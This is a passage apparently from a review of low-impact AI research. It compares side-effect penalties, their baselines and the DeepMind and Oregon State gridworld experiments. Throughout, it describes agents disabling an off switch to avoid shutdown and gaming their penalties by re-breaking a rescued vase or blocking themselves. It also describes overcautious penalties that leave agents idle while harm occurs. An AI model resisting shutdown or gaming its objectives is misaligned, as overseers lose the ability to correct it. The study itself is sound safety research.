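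In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a post from the same month, Armstrong also argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, while its one auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button. Each step towards or away from the red button changes how soon the robot could reach it, and so adds to the penalty. If the robot walks from seven squares away to three, the penalties add up to γ³ − γ⁷, or about 0.25 with γ = 0.9.

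Now suppose the robot can temporarily block itself from moving towards the red button. It incurs one penalty for doing so and then walks to the blue button without further penalty, because its position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red one. The robot never wanted to press the red button, but it gives up the ability to do so in order to lower its later penalties. A commenter replied that this might sometimes be desirable, if it led the agent to gain power narrowly rather than generally.

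The starting-state and inaction baselines share this flaw, so the flaw is no reason to prefer one over the other. Armstrong later traced it to how such penalties are calculated, which involves working out the best the agent could do from each state.

### The future-inaction baseline

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, compared the starting-state and inaction baselines with one they called future inaction, where the default is that the agent stops acting from now on. For an action taken at time *t*, the agent predicts the state *τ* steps later if it does nothing for all *τ* steps, and if it takes the action and then does nothing for the remaining *τ* − 1.

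This is essentially the stepwise baseline with an inaction rollout. Naiff and Goel preferred it partly because the agent only has to predict the effects of what it might do next, not reconstruct a past in which it never existed. They acknowledged its familiar problems. A self-driving car that stops acting in a curve will crash, and the designer has to choose a *τ* long enough to reveal delayed effects.

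They also described a compromise, in which the agent chooses a policy for the whole window of *τ* steps and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. On the trip to the store, if the window includes opening the door, closing it and the gust of wind, the agent avoids the penalty for the vase by closing the door. If the window ends before the wind arrives, the comparison leaves out the damage. The agent can also still rescue a vase and put it back within the same window.

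Naiff and Goel thought that some short-term offsetting was acceptable and often useful. They were more worried about an agent that tries to reverse changes it made long ago, because others may have made decisions that depend on those changes. A short window prevents this, but catching slow damage requires a longer one, which allows such reversals again.

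## Should the penalty count gains in ability or only losses?

After choosing a baseline, the designer must also decide which differences from it count. Both penalties depend on d, the baseline value minus the current value. Relative reachability by default uses the decrease-only penalty, max(d, 0), and AUP uses the absolute-difference penalty, |d|. If a state's reachability is 0.4 in the baseline and 0.9 in the current state, d is −0.5, so the decrease-only penalty is 0 and the absolute-difference penalty is 0.5.

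The DeepMind group counted only losses in ability, so that an agent that prevents an accident would not be penalized as much as one that causes it. Turner also counted gains, because he wanted the agent to accept being switched off.

### Causing an accident and preventing one

In June 2018, Krakovna and colleagues argued against symmetric distances, like the one in the older low-impact proposals, using the example of an irreversible event such as a vase breaking. Preventing the event instead of causing it swaps the current state and the baseline, so a symmetric distance gives the same penalty for preventing the break as for causing it.

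Reachability depends on direction, since an agent can break an intact vase but can't restore a broken one. The paper therefore classed preventing an irreversible event as a reversible effect, which under its own requirements should receive a smaller penalty than an irreversible one. Krakovna later called this property "asymmetry".

Taking absolute values removes the asymmetry. Swapping the current state with the baseline reverses the sign of every d but leaves |d| unchanged. In the earlier two-state example, the penalty for saving the vase therefore equals the penalty for breaking it.

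Krakovna gave up part of this argument in her exchange with Turner. She had thought asymmetry was necessary to stop an agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, but the stepwise baseline prevents that whether the penalty is symmetric or asymmetric. She still thought a measure shouldn't treat causing an effect and preventing one alike. In her example, the driving agent would crash if it did nothing, so under an absolute-difference penalty with rollouts, the penalty for staying on the road grows with the harm the crash would do.

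Suppose the agent gains 50 points for arriving and loses 10 points, for each bystander a crash would hit, if it steers past a certain spot. With four bystanders, the agent steers, because it gains 50 points and loses 40. With six, it would lose 60 points by steering, so it does nothing and the car hits all six. A decrease-only penalty for steering would be zero however many bystanders there were.

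Turner answered that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action, which avoids a new comparison at every bend. Krakovna objected that the comparison would then run from the moment of launch, much like the inaction baseline, so the agent could again be penalized for people's reactions to the car. The designer also can't always predict when doing nothing will become dangerous. Turner relied on intent verification to handle the reactions, and suggested keeping the agent in a laboratory, where doing nothing is harmless. That doesn't help an agent that has to drive, though it may be enough for one that answers questions.

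Another commenter argued that an agent could warn people of a natural disaster only if the penalty also allowed it to cause one. Turner disagreed, arguing that an agent with the task of saving people would gain nothing by causing a disaster and would expect people to switch it off if it tried. This is a good reason to think the agent wouldn't want to cause a disaster, but a penalty strict enough to prevent one whatever the agent wants may also prevent the warning.

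### Why Turner counted gains

In the first version of their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues described a housekeeping agent whose only task is to vacuum. Toppling the table to clean underneath makes the agent less able to set the table, while accidentally turning on a stove burner lets it make an omelette sooner. The absolute-difference penalty applies to both changes. A decrease-only penalty would apply to the burner only if turning it on also made the agent less able to achieve some auxiliary goal.

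A commenter on Turner's post asked why accidentally helping some goal should be as bad as accidentally hurting it. In the burner example, the faster omelette does no harm. The gain is only a sign that the agent changed something in the kitchen, and many such changes are harmless or welcome.

The case for counting gains is stronger when the gain itself is dangerous, as on the off-switch board. *Towards a New Impact Measure* introduced this board as Survival Incentive, and Turner and colleagues later renamed it Correction. The agent will be shut down before it reaches its goal unless it interferes with the switch. The best hidden score is 0, which the agent gets by letting itself be switched off.

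If the agent does nothing, it is switched off and can't pursue any goal. Compared with that outcome, disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue every goal it could achieve while running. Every decrease d is therefore negative or zero, so max(d, 0) gives no penalty, however large the penalty weight. With |d|, the penalty equals all the ability the agent keeps by staying on. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that agents using either relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases, and left it alone when the penalty counted all differences.

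The result also depends on the baseline. One reader asked Turner whether AUP would penalise an agent more for seizing control from people or for letting them put it in a box. The reader guessed the box, because an agent in a box can do less. Turner answered that AUP would penalise seizing control more, because the agent would end up in the box if it did nothing.

The September post extends this to an agent that isn't sure what people will do. Suppose the agent expects them to switch it off with probability 0.8, and its ability to pursue other goals is 1 while it is running and 0 once it is off. If it waits, its expected ability is 0.2.

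| Action | Expected ability afterwards | Decrease-only penalty | Absolute-difference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shut itself down | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The absolute-difference penalty discourages the agent from resisting shutdown and from shutting itself down unprompted. Turner and colleagues associated avoiding both behaviors with corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction. The decrease-only penalty discourages the agent only from shutting itself down.

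When people are unlikely to use the switch, the penalty for disabling it is small, but so is the benefit. If the probability that they use it is 0.01, disabling it raises the agent's expected ability by only 0.01 and its expected reward by only a hundredth of the reward for finishing the task. With a fixed scale, a penalty weight that deters the agent when shutdown is certain therefore also deters it when shutdown is unlikely.

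Turner and colleagues saw a further advantage in not needing a correct model of what people want, which preference learning would require. Turner also expected the penalty to discourage an agent from improving itself. He told Krakovna that without a penalty on gains, the rest of the measure would have to be exactly right, because the agent it restrained might be extremely capable.

Turner suspected that relative reachability might strengthen the motive to resist shutdown, but it doesn't on the off-switch board. The agent is off in the baseline too, so it loses nothing by being switched off. The problem arises when people switch the agent off because of something it did. It would still be running in the inaction baseline, so shutdown counts as the loss of every state it could have reached. If the penalty continues after shutdown, the agent can reduce the penalty by disabling the switch. The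 absolute-difference penalty has the same flaw because it also counts losses.

### Does the penalty leave the agent anything useful to do?

Krakovna agreed that penalising gains counteracts the motive to survive, but thought it could "cripple" the agent by making it choose worse solutions than safety required. For example, a robot might have to fetch ten boxes from a storeroom with a jammed door. Repairing the door rather than climbing through the window would save 3 points of effort per trip, or 30 in total, but would also make everything else in the room easier to reach. If the absolute-difference penalty for that gain is 40 points, the robot climbs through the window ten times. A decrease-only penalty doesn't count the gain, so the robot repairs the door.

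Turner was glad that his agent wouldn't improve itself much. He had in mind a system that would help researchers solve specific technical problems in AI safety, which doesn't require much power over the world. Krakovna thought low impact was the wrong aim, because people build advanced AI to have a large beneficial impact. As the storeroom robot shows, penalizing gains can also hinder less ambitious systems, though how much depends on the penalty weight.

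Shah had a more general worry about Turner's requirements for an impact measure. A penalty of 1.01 for every action except the no-op would make Turner's 2018 agent do nothing forever, yet Shah pointed out that it met every requirement except that the measure be based on a natural concept. He wanted to add a requirement that the agent be able to do something useful. He also doubted that any measure could prevent every catastrophe and still allow useful work without depending on human values.

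This applies to a decrease-only penalty as well, since useful work often uses things up. But Shah also argued against penalising gains in particular. If the penalty applied directly to changes in what people could achieve, instead of using the agent's abilities as a stand-in, the agent would never help anyone, because help increases what people can achieve. The more closely the agent's abilities track people's, the more AUP should have the same effect.

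A robot can increase other people's abilities without increasing its own. If it teaches a child to read, it may gain no ability itself, so AUP need not penalise it. Shah's argument does work for a robot that builds a road, because the road makes travel easier for the robot as well as for everyone else.

Turner replied that people's approval would make the penalty less even-handed. An action that makes people more likely to switch the agent off changes its abilities, so the agent would prefer actions they approve of. Shah thought this helped, but not enough, because the agent still couldn't stop an asteroid that was about to wipe everyone out, even if it knew people wanted it to. And if AUP relied mainly on approval, he would regard it as a way of learning human values, whereas Turner had wanted a measure that didn't depend on them. Turner agreed that AUP should be more lenient in some ways,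 but thought it far too early to conclude that no measure could work, since he had worked on this one for only two months.

### A supervisor's signal or an obstacle

Krakovna also questioned what the off-switch board tests. The agent should leave the switch alone if it is a supervisor's way of stopping the agent, but should disable it and finish if it is only an obstacle, like a trapdoor in the way. The board contains no information about which it is, and she noted that an earlier board for testing whether agents accept interruption also lacks this information.

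Turner suggested raising N, the impact budget, if the agent failed to overcome obstacles. On this board, the reward for finishing exceeds the penalty for disabling the switch when λ is below about one half, or N is above about 200. That threshold is the same whether the switch is a signal or an obstacle, so a designer who raises N to get the agent past trapdoors also lets it override the supervisor.

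His other reply was that a switch in a simulated world differs from the agent's real off switch. The designer would scale the penalty by the impact of some small movement within the simulation. Even if a clever agent realised it was in a simulation, avoiding real shutdown would be an enormous change on that scale. A budget large enough for the agent to get past the simulated obstacle would therefore be too small for it to resist the people running the experiment.

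This answer is reasonable for games, but it doesn't help when a real obstacle threatens to disable a real robot, because preventing that preserves as much ability as blocking a supervisor does. Krakovna concluded that the agent needs to know where the obstacle comes from. Another commenter extended the point to changes of goal, which an agent should accept only from some people and in some situations.

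### When other people create new possibilities

People's reactions to the agent can also create gains, which is why Turner doubted that relative reachability should use the absolute difference, |d|. Suppose a robot delivers timber to a man, who then builds a boat. The robot could already reach 60 of 100 equally weighted states, and the boat lets it reach the other 40. Ignoring discounting, the absolute-difference penalty under the inaction baseline is 0.4 at every step after the boat is finished, so the robot has a reason to stop the man from building it. The decrease-only penalty is zero.

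As with the repainted fence, the stepwise baseline with a long enough rollout applies the penalty only to the delivery, but the robot could still try to restrict the man's choices before making it.

AUP with random rewards responds much less to the boat than relative reachability does. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the robot can stay wherever it likes, the best reward it can reach averages 60/61 without the boat and 100/101 with it. The difference is less than 0.01, compared with 0.4 for relative reachability. This supports Turner's point about combining absolute differences with relative reachability. However, AUP is just as insensitive to losses here: if the robot sank the boat and lost those 40 states, the penalty would be less than 0.01 under AUP and 0.4 under relative reachability. With one auxiliary reward for each state, as in Turner's first experiments,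 AUP would respond to the boat much as relative reachability does.

### Why one function cannot meet both demands

A small example illustrates the disagreement. A robot earns 1 point for sweeping a workshop, and the measure averages the penalty over several abilities, each worth 1 while the robot is operational and 0 once it isn't. In one workshop, a burst pipe will flood the room and ruin the robot before it finishes sweeping, unless the robot closes a valve. In another, a supervisor will switch the robot off before it finishes, unless it jams the switch. The last row of the table shows a robot that causes a flood itself.

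| Action | Each ability if the robot does nothing | Each ability after the action | d | Decrease-only penalty | Absolute-difference penalty | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | The robot does it |
| Jam the switch | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | The robot doesn't do it |
| Cause a flood | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The robot doesn't do it |

Let f be any function of d, and β the penalty weight. The robot closes the valve only if β × f(−1) is less than 1, the value of finishing. It leaves the switch alone only if β × f(−1) is more than 1. No choice of f and β satisfies both conditions, because d is −1 for both the valve and the switch.

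A compromise could count gains at half the rate of losses. With β at 3, the penalty is 3 for causing a flood and 1.5 for either closing the valve or jamming the switch. This meets the wording of the June 2018 requirement, since the penalty for causing the flood is larger than the penalty for preventing it, and the robot accepts shutdown. But the robot also lets the workshop flood, because the 1.5-point penalty for closing the valve exceeds the reward for sweeping.

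The conflict disappears if the two gains differ in size. Suppose the measure tracks 100 abilities, saving a vase preserves one of them, and disabling the switch preserves all 100. The average absolute difference is 0.01 for the vase and 1 for the switch. If each action brings 1 point of reward, any β between 1 and 100 lets the robot save the vase but not disable the switch. So the absolute-difference penalty can allow small rescues, but it fails with large ones such as the flood, which people would most want the robot to carry out.

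The designer could also reward the agent with 10 points for closing the valve. Any β × f(−1) between 1 and 10 would then give the right behaviour in both workshops. But this requires the designer to think of the flood in advance, and an impact measure was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Handling shutdown separately

Krakovna observed that the two groups didn't have to agree on a function, because either function works with either measure. A designer who wants only to avoid side effects can use max(d, 0), and one who also wants to limit the agent's power can use |d|. For shutdown, she preferred to look for a more specialised technique before accepting the drawbacks of penalising every gain.

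Turner moved in the other direction. The version of AUP he later favoured uses the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward. A commenter asked what it would mean for an agent to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Krakovna objected that this version could not prevent side effects even in principle, whereas AUP with random rewards can prevent them by penalising decreases in ability. For example, an agent rewarded only for moving boxes can break a vase without changing its ability to move boxes.

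*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes a specialised technique that uses a reward function designed to give agents preferences only between runs of the same length. Among 20-step runs, such an agent prefers those in which it collects more coins, but it has no preference between a 20-step run and a 40-step run. The researchers tested the idea on simple agents in gridworlds that contain coins and a button for delaying shutdown.

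An agent of this kind has no reason to jam the switch in the workshop, and a designer could combine the method with a decrease-only penalty for side effects. But if the flood also ends the run, the agent has no reason to close the valve either, so the designer would still have to specify which endings the agent should prevent.

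## What did the two groups' experiments show?

In early 2019, both groups published the kind of ablation study that Krakovna had called for. They wrote their code separately, though each group thanked the other's lead author in its paper for feedback.

### DeepMind's 24 penalties

The June 2018 version of the DeepMind paper compared five penalties, none of which used Turner's baseline or his deviation measure. For the 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues built penalties by combining each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and their own implementation of AUP's measure.

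Unreachability had two forms, discounted (with γ = 0.99) and undiscounted. Relative reachability had four, because each of those could be decrease-only or absolute-difference. AUP had only two, both discounted, because its undiscounted values did not converge. Combining these eight measures with three baselines gave 24 penalties. The stepwise penalties all used inaction rollouts.

A tabular Q-learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes with each penalty. It began by acting entirely at random, explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and did not explore in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled the hidden score so that 1 stands for the behaviour the designer wants and 0 for the misbehaviour the board tests for.

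They also tuned the penalty weight, β, by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty on each board and keeping the one with the best hidden score over the last 100 episodes. A designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to tune against. A pass therefore means that some β works on that board, and the next board may need a different one. Failures are stronger evidence, because the penalty failed at all eight values.

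The table lists the boards on which each penalty failed.

| Penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction (no off-switch test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted, decrease-only | Sushi | Vase, off switch | none |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Sushi | Vase | none |
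| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decrease-only | Sushi | off switch | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Sushi | Vase | none |
| AUP, discounted, decrease-only | Sushi | Vase (some of the time), off switch | none |
| AUP, discounted, absolute | Sushi | Vase | none |

The original sushi board offered no reward, and the agents' training did not converge on it, so *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* added a goal cell that is worth 50 points and ends the episode. Moving loses no points. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, which means it took the sushi by accident roughly one time in five. With relative reachability or AUP and the starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0, which means the agent took the sushi every time. With either of the other two baselines, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty, including the undiscounted form of relative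 reachability, under which the agent had sometimes taken the sushi by accident in June 2018.

In the Vase experiment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Every absolute-difference penalty with that baseline led to the same behaviour. Undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted, decrease-only relative reachability passed because neither penalises the rescue.

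Discounted, decrease-only AUP left the vase safe some of the time, which surprised Krakovna and colleagues. They suspected that the values had not converged. That seems right. The penalty still gives the agent a small reason to put the vase back, so the result looks more like unfinished learning than an advantage of AUP.

In the Box environment, an agent with no penalty scored 0. Relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1 with all three baselines, and unreachability scored 0 with all three.

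In the off-switch experiment, DeepMind tested only the starting-state and inaction baselines, because its method for computing rollouts assumed a deterministic world. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under all eight penalties. With the inaction baseline, decrease-only penalties let the agent disable the switch, but absolute-difference penalties did not. The unreachability penalty also kept the agent from disabling it, presumably because once the agent disables the switch, it can no longer reach the switched-off state that serves as the baseline.

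Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the best performers were relative reachability and AUP with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The last of these passes Sushi, Vase and Box only in its decrease-only form, and with that form the agent disables the off switch. None of the 16 penalties the group ran on all four boards passed all of them. The natural candidate to do so was an absolute-difference penalty with the stepwise baseline, which Oregon State could run on the off-switch board but DeepMind could not.

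### Oregon State's five boards

Turner and colleagues called their boards Box, Dog, Survival, Conveyor and Sushi in the first version of their 2019 paper. In the revision, they renamed them Options, Damage, Correction, Offset and Interference, and replaced the dog with a person and the sushi with a pallet. The pattern of passes and failures is the same in both versions.

Four of the boards match DeepMind's. In the other, Damage, the agent has to reach its goal without bumping into someone pacing in its way.

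According to the first version, a Q-learning agent learned 30 random auxiliary rewards over 6,000 episodes. It took random actions 80 per cent of the time for the first 4,000 episodes and 10 per cent after that. The discount factor was 0.996 and the penalty weight λ was 0.67.

Two of the agents used Q-learning alone. "Standard" had no penalty, and "model-free AUP" compared each action with a single step of waiting. The other agents were planners, which used a perfect simulator to look nine steps ahead and chose the best plan they found. All the planners except the one with relative reachability used the auxiliary Q-values that model-free AUP had learned. Three of the planners were copies of full AUP, each with one design choice changed.

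| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
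| AUP, decrease-only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Only full AUP passed every test, and it needed the simulator. Model-free AUP is closer to what a designer could use without a simulator. It failed only Correction, because it misses delayed effects, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they didn't know how to capture those without a model.

Full AUP passed all five boards with the same penalty weight, which was in one respect a harder test than DeepMind's. However, the result depends on the discount factor. In the first version of the paper, model-free AUP did best at a γ of about 0.996. At lower values, the agent incurred heavy penalties just for moving, because its prospects depended too much on its position.

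Suppose each step takes the agent one cell further from every source of auxiliary reward. Each step then multiplies the discounted auxiliary reward it can expect by γ. With γ = 0.9, that reward falls by 10 per cent per step, which brings a penalty of 0.067 points at the default λ, so five steps cancel the third of a point the agent gains by finishing. With γ = 0.996, the penalty is less than 0.003 points per step. But when γ was very close to 1, the agent needed too much experience to learn the Q-values.

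### What the comparison with relative reachability tests

The table supports the paper's claim that AUP matches or outperforms relative reachability, since full AUP passed five boards and relative reachability passed three. But it provides little evidence about whether measuring reachability is worse than measuring the ability to pursue other goals.

The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline, a decrease-only penalty and discounting. AUP failed only Offset when given the inaction baseline, and only Correction when given a decrease-only penalty. The relative reachability agent, which had both settings, failed exactly those two boards. The two settings are therefore enough to explain its failures, without reference to reachability itself. Turner and colleagues expected the agent to pass all five boards if it had AUP's settings.

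DeepMind's Vase results show that the Offset failure also depends on the discounting. The agents differed in penalty weight too. Turner and colleagues gave relative reachability a budget of 500, equivalent to a λ of 0.2, "to achieve reasonable performance". This weaker penalty can't explain either failure. On Correction, a decrease-only penalty for disabling the switch is zero at any weight. On Offset, once the agent has its reward, even a small recurring penalty gives it a reason to put the vase back.

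DeepMind's study compared discounted relative reachability directly with discounted AUP, using the same baselines, functions and boards for both. The results agreed in 21 of 22 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues attributed the exception, the Vase result, to poor convergence. On these boards, the choice between reachability and attainable utility made no clear difference.

Neither group ran relative reachability with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences on an off-switch board. DeepMind showed that this combination passes Sushi, Vase and Box, and that an agent using relative reachability with absolute differences and the inaction baseline leaves the switch alone. Turner's expectation is therefore very plausible, but it relies on combining results from different penalties.

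### Where the studies agree

DeepMind tested counterparts of five of Oregon State's agents: full AUP, the three altered versions and relative reachability. It had no Damage board and did not test stepwise penalties with the off switch. That leaves 18 combinations of penalty and board that both groups tested, and the results match in 17 of them.

In both groups' experiments, the starting-state baseline made the agent interfere with a process it should leave alone, and the inaction baseline made it return a rescued vase to the belt when the penalty was discounted or counted gains. The stepwise baseline avoided both behaviours. Both groups also found that, with the inaction baseline, a penalty that counts only decreases does nothing to protect the off switch.

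The agreement between the two groups' results is decent evidence that the behaviours come from the penalties and not from a quirk of one program. DeepMind's agents learned by trial and error, while most of Oregon State's planned with a simulator, and the groups used different discount factors, reward scales and methods of setting the penalty weight. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* called the agreement encouraging for reproducibility and noted the one exception, the starting-state baseline with the off switch.

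### Why did the off-switch results differ?

At DeepMind, every penalty with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone. At Oregon State, AUP with that baseline disabled it.

Krakovna and colleagues tentatively attributed their result to the fact that disabling the switch is irreversible. Once the agent disables it, the agent can no longer reach any state with a working switch, although it could reach all of them at the start. That is a large loss under a measure that gives every state equal weight.

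Random auxiliary rewards produce only a small penalty for disabling the switch. Suppose a board has 40 states, disabling the switch rules out half of them, and the agent can stay wherever a given auxiliary reward is highest. Ignoring discounting, the best reward it can reach averages 40/41 before and 20/21 after, a fall of about 2.4 per cent. At Oregon State's λ, the penalty is 0.016 points per step, or about 0.1 points over six steps. Finishing earns the agent a third of a point, so it disables the switch. Under relative reachability, the measured loss would be half of all states.

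This explains the failure in Oregon State's experiments well enough, but it explains the passes in DeepMind's less convincingly, because unreachability and AUP passed there as well as relative reachability.

How each group tuned the penalty weight is a more likely cause. Turner and colleagues reported that AUP with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone when λ was above 1, where finishing the task is no longer worthwhile. It failed at the default of 0.67, which they used for their table. DeepMind tried values of its penalty weight, β, that differed by a factor of 3,000 and kept whichever gave the best hidden score. On the off-switch board, an agent gets the best available score by giving up on its goal and letting itself be switched off, so this search would favour a very high β if one produced that behaviour.

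For example, suppose that an agent that disables the switch loses 0.5β at each of the six steps to the goal, and an agent that is switched off loses β once. The agent then scores 50 − 3β points if it disables the switch and reaches the goal, and −β if it is switched off.

| β | Disable the switch and finish | Accept shutdown | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | −10 | Disables the switch |
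| 30 | −40 | −30 | Accepts shutdown |

DeepMind's search included both values and would have selected 30. If the search had been limited to values up to 10, this penalty would have failed, as it did at Oregon State.

The tuning explanation is also consistent with DeepMind's failures on this board, since a decrease-only penalty that starts at zero stays zero whatever the value of β. Rerunning the starting-state agents with the same β on every board would be a simple check of the explanation.

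The same penalty can also produce different results depending on how the programmer represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues mention that the contrast between decrease-only and absolute-difference penalties does not appear on an older interruption board from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. On that board, an interrupted agent gets stuck where it is and the episode continues, whereas on Turner's board the episode ends. Both are reasonable ways to represent an off switch in a toy world.

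### Passes that prove little

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passed Sushi, although the other measures fail there with that baseline. The starting state is always unreachable on that board, so the agent loses β points at every step until it reaches the goal, which is in effect a penalty for taking time.

If β is 1 and the direct route takes eight steps, the agent loses 8 points by walking straight to the goal and 10 if it takes two extra steps to push the sushi aside, so it leaves the sushi alone to save time. If the shortest route went through the sushi, the same penalty would encourage the agent to push it aside. DeepMind wrote in its summary that this penalty avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

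Some tests could be passed without an impact penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on Vase, and Oregon State's Standard agent, which also had no penalty, passed both Offset and Interference. Passing one of these tests with a penalty shows only that the penalty introduced no new problem. Agents without a penalty failed DeepMind's Box and Oregon State's Options and Damage, so passing those tests is evidence that a penalty prevents damage. Options is the same board as Box, so the two studies together contain only two distinct tests in which a penalty had to stop an agent from damaging something.

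An agent can also pass a test by behaving in a way that would be undesirable in practice. In Turner's first experiments, described in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the AUP agent avoided running over a dog, but it waited until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path. The penalty for stepping into the path took into account what would happen if the agent then stopped there, and the dog would have run into it. Near the end of the plan, the comparison covered too little time for that collision to happen. The agent reached the goal without hurting the dog, so this counted as a success.

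### Did the results match the predictions?

In her 2018 breakdown, Krakovna had predicted the effect of each design choice, and DeepMind reported in its summary that the results were consistent with her predictions. The starting-state baseline led to interference and the stepwise baseline prevented offsetting, as she had expected. Her most specific prediction was that the inaction baseline would lead to offsetting only where the penalty for preventing an event was above zero. The Vase results closely matched this, since changing undiscounted relative reachability from decrease-only to absolute differences was enough to make the agent put the vase back.

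DeepMind's decrease-only penalties protected the off switch when the baseline was the starting state, which fits the breakdown less well. In the breakdown, an agent's willingness to be switched off depended on the function alone, with absolute differences protecting the switch and decrease-only penalties failing to. Either the function and the baseline interact here, or the tuning of β obscured the pattern.

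Turner had made a forecast too. In a September 2018 post, he tested AUP on seven boards and predicted that relative reachability would pass the first six and fail only the off-switch board. He was right about the off-switch board, but in his own 2019 experiment, relative reachability also failed one of the other six, the conveyor belt with the vase, at least in the discounted form he tested.

The forecasts succeeded partly because the researchers had built or chosen the boards to bring out incentives they had already worked out. Krakovna and colleagues said they used toy boards because the good and bad behaviours would be harder to isolate in a more complex setting. This is a sensible way to check an argument, since the agents could have behaved differently from the forecasts, and in one case they did. But a board designed around a known flaw can't show how often that flaw would matter in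 a kitchen or a warehouse, and it is unlikely to reveal a flaw that nobody has thought of.

For the same reason, the number of boards a method passes is a poor measure of its quality. In DeepMind's experiments, the stepwise baseline passed every board with both relative reachability and AUP, but no board required the agent to clean up a delayed effect of its own action, such as wind coming in through a front door it had left open. Using absolute differences also looks harmless, but rescuing one vase was the only gain any task required. A board with a burst pipe and a valve could have reversed the ranking. No board included people who react to the agent's actions, although Turner and Krakovna had argued at length about such reactions.

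Turner acknowledged that his first tests were limited. He repeated someone's comparison of them to demonstrating the intelligence of AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a perfectly rational agent, by showing that it can learn tic-tac-toe. He still thought the tests supported the basic premises of his reasoning, but he thought only the off-switch board "really lets AUP shine". The two 2019 studies disagreed on that same board.

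## What did the two groups still disagree about?

By spring 2019, Krakovna and Turner agreed on most of the engineering but still disagreed about the more basic questions of what impact is and why anyone should limit it. They both treated the baseline, the deviation measure and the function applied to it as separate choices, and they measured impact by the options an agent still had. Both used the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts, which *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* called "a better baseline anyway", though Krakovna changed her mind about it the following year.

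### World states or abilities?

When Krakovna named the penalty on gains as the biggest difference between the methods, Turner strongly disagreed. He suspected that she was picturing AUP as a variant of relative reachability. He argued that to use relative reachability in the real world, an agent would have to guess the state of the whole world from its observations, and also guess the state that inaction would have produced. It would then have to work out which states it could reach from each of the two, and how much every state mattered. An AUP agent would only have to predict its own future observations and estimate how well it could score on goals defined over them.

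In April 2019, Turner thought only a handful of people had understood the point. Krakovna thought the problem was his language, not a missing idea. She asked him what it meant for a method to be "about" states, and listed several other phrases of his that she found vague. Turner replied by comparing AUP to a calculator, whose output depends on the physical state of the solar system even though its sums aren't about the solar system.

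Some of this was a dispute about words. Turner accepted that in a Markov decision process, where the agent observes the state directly, AUP's penalty has to depend on states. Shah, who discussed the matter with both of them, separated Turner's theory of impact from his method. According to the theory, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. The method, AUP, is an attempt to build a penalty from that theory without knowing what people want. Shah thought many of Turner's claims were about the theory, and that relative reachability had no comparable theory behind it. He didn't think the methods themselves were hugely different.

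Turner did give an example where the two measures disagree. It compares an action that rotates a distant shell of the universe, which nobody can ever reach, with one that ruins the planet apart from what one person needs to survive. Relative reachability treats the rotation as the bigger change, because every state that was reachable before had the shell in its old position and can no longer be reached.

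Suppose the planet has 100 possible states and the shell has two positions, for 200 states in all. The agent can reach all 100 planet states at the start but only ten after the planet is ruined. The table gives the average penalty without discounting, assuming the agent can stay in the best state it can reach. The AUP columns leave out the scale term.

| Action | Relative reachability | AUP, random reward for each state | AUP, one indicator reward per state |
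|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the shell | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Ruin the planet | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

AUP with random rewards gets the order right because the agent can replace a lost state with another that scores almost as well. An indicator reward allows no such replacement, so AUP makes the same mistake as relative reachability. The example therefore shows a weakness in tracking every state separately, but switching to rewards fixes it only if the designer also picks suitable ones.

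A designer could also fix relative reachability in this case by leaving the shell out of the description of the world. Turner said the problem went beyond the description, and gave a more ordinary example in which an agent has one chance to paint part of a wall yellow and can't remove the paint in any reasonable time. Relative reachability penalises painting the wall more than wrecking the surroundings, because the agent can no longer reach any state with a clean wall. Shah agreed that AUP would penalise the paint much less, which leaves more of its penalty for gains in power. He thought relative reachability could do the same if it tracked a few features of the world instead of complete states.

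Krakovna then worked out when each measure doesn't depend on how the designer describes the world. She started from the coarsest description that still distinguishes any two situations that people value differently. If nobody cares what colour a vase is, this description doesn't mention colour. If the designer then adds the colours green and blue, an auxiliary reward for having a vase stays the same, but a random reward may score green and blue vases differently, so AUP's penalty can change. Relative reachability also changes if it counts individual states, but not if it measures whether the agent can reach the set of states with a vase of either colour.

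On this analysis, either both measures pass or both fail. The same method answers the earlier objection about a vase with nine possible positions, because "intact" counts as one set no matter how many positions it contains. But finding the coarsest description requires knowing which differences people care about.

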